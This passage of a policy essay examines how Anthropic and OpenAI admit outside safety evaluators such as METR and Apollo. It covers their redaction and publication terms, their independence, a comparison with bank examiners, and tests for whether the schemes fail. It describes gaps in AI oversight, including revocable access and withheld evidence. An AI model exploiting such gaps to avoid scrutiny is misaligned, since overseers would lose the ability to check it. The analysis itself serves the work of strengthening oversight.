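Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over publication, and that Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

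Evaluators' disclosure terms have improved since the summer. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The Hugging Face investigators wrote that they and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe some important redactions, according to Redwood Research. Apollo, by contrast, is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

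But readers still cannot see redacted evidence, even if reviewers may complain about the redaction. Before METR published its November report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The embedded team's work was separate from that review, but its terms also let Anthropic remove confidential information, so its reports could have the same weakness.

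OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that is hardest to find in documents.

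The other three agreements are narrower. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi compares to contract work. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

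An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it and who chooses it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators at this level to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it for money. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But each company still selects its evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

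METR's embedded team also works apart from the rest of the organisation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but colleagues who might notice a mistake in the team's reasoning cannot check the underlying evidence.

By 5 December 2026, METR had not published any report identified as the embedded team's work. OpenAI's assessors had signed their agreements less than three weeks earlier, and their reports were still to come. Because there are no results yet, both schemes can be judged only on their terms.

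### What bank examiners can do that METR cannot

Anthropic made the comparison with banks because large banks know more about their own risks than outsiders do, and regulators therefore station examiners inside them. The company admitted that the comparison is imperfect.

The largest difference between METR's access and that of American bank examiners is legal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog called METR's access "voluntary and revocable" and warned that a company could cooperate while findings were harmless, then narrow access when an audit threatened its training plans. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months, and a bank cannot withdraw the examiners' access. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order changes, impose fines and remove executives.

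METR can warn the public directly, which is an advantage over bank examiners, but it cannot make Anthropic do anything. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so the public depends on the regulator to act.

Legal powers are also not enough by themselves. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. If a law gave AI evaluators a right of entry, an agency would still have to be willing to act on what they discovered.

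### What would count as failure?

On 14 October METR proposed conditions for outside assessments, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These conditions are a starting point for tests that do not depend on a company's own description of success.

A reasonable deadline for Anthropic is mid-April 2027, six months after the announcement. By then the embedded team should have published at least one assessment that explains what it could not see. The arrangement will have failed if it has produced nothing by then, or if Anthropic narrows the team's access after an unfavourable finding. It will have done well if the team reveals a problem that Anthropic had not disclosed and Anthropic changes something as a result.

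OpenAI described its agreements as a "first phase", so the test is whether a broader phase follows. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a longer assessment in early 2027, and METR has a preliminary agreement for a second project, though its scope is not settled. If by the end of June both projects have lapsed and nobody is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, it would be fair to call the first phase a substitute for what Altman promised.

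When evaluators report no serious problem, the result is hard to interpret because they may have missed one. A company could help by letting a third party plant fake incident records and counting how many the evaluators find. If they found only two out of ten, a clean report should not reassure readers much.

### What OpenAI promised and what it delivered

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, who says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The lack of standards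 is a good reason to start small, but it does not explain why Altman promised more.

OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi considers it plausible that the assessments meet those commitments. OpenAI can therefore keep one promise through this programme, break another and still improve on the summer, when two researchers had three weeks. A critic who reports only the broken promise omits that improvement. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, so it did not disclose the shortfall.

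Anthropic has been more careful in its claims. According to thezvi, Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

### Accepting, campaigning and calling it enough

Much of the argument about partial measures comes from confusing accepting a measure, campaigning for it and calling it sufficient. Someone who accepts a measure would rather have it than not and does not try to block it. Someone who campaigns for it puts time, money or influence into it. Someone who calls it sufficient says that no further protection is needed. Supporters may take "this isn't enough" as opposition, and critics may take "this is good news" as a claim that the problem is solved.

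Much of the disagreement about embedded evaluators disappears once we separate accepting the measure from calling it sufficient. Krell, thezvi and Amodei all accept it, but none of them calls it sufficient. Krell said he would rather have METR inside Anthropic than not, although he doubts that six people can do the job. thezvi is glad that OpenAI let outsiders in but insists that it did not keep Altman's promise. Amodei campaigns for embedded evaluators but wants four other requirements in the same law.

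The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to put effort, and as with the invented publication law, it can depend on the odds of passing something stronger. Suppose that persuading more companies to admit evaluators would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points on average, and that a law giving evaluators a right of entry would cut it by one percentage point. A campaigner who thinks the law has a 20% chance of passing should work for it, while one who thinks the chance is 5% should work on persuading companies.

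Some people also give up more than others by accepting the scheme. A blogger who welcomes it gives up almost nothing. METR gives up staff time and lends the companies its reputation, which could reassure the public more than the access justifies. A legislator who accepts voluntary evaluators in place of a law may give up the stronger measure altogether. METR can reduce the risk of false reassurance by stating prominently what it was not allowed to examine, and legislators can avoid losing the stronger measure by refusing to treat the evaluators as a reason to drop a bill.

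People who want a halt to superintelligence also disagree with Amodei on substance. They doubt that better information would make present methods safe, so they value evaluators mainly as practice for verifying a future ban. Amodei expects the information to help companies build powerful AI safely. Both sides can support the work of the six people at Anthropic but hope the resulting reports lead to opposite decisions.
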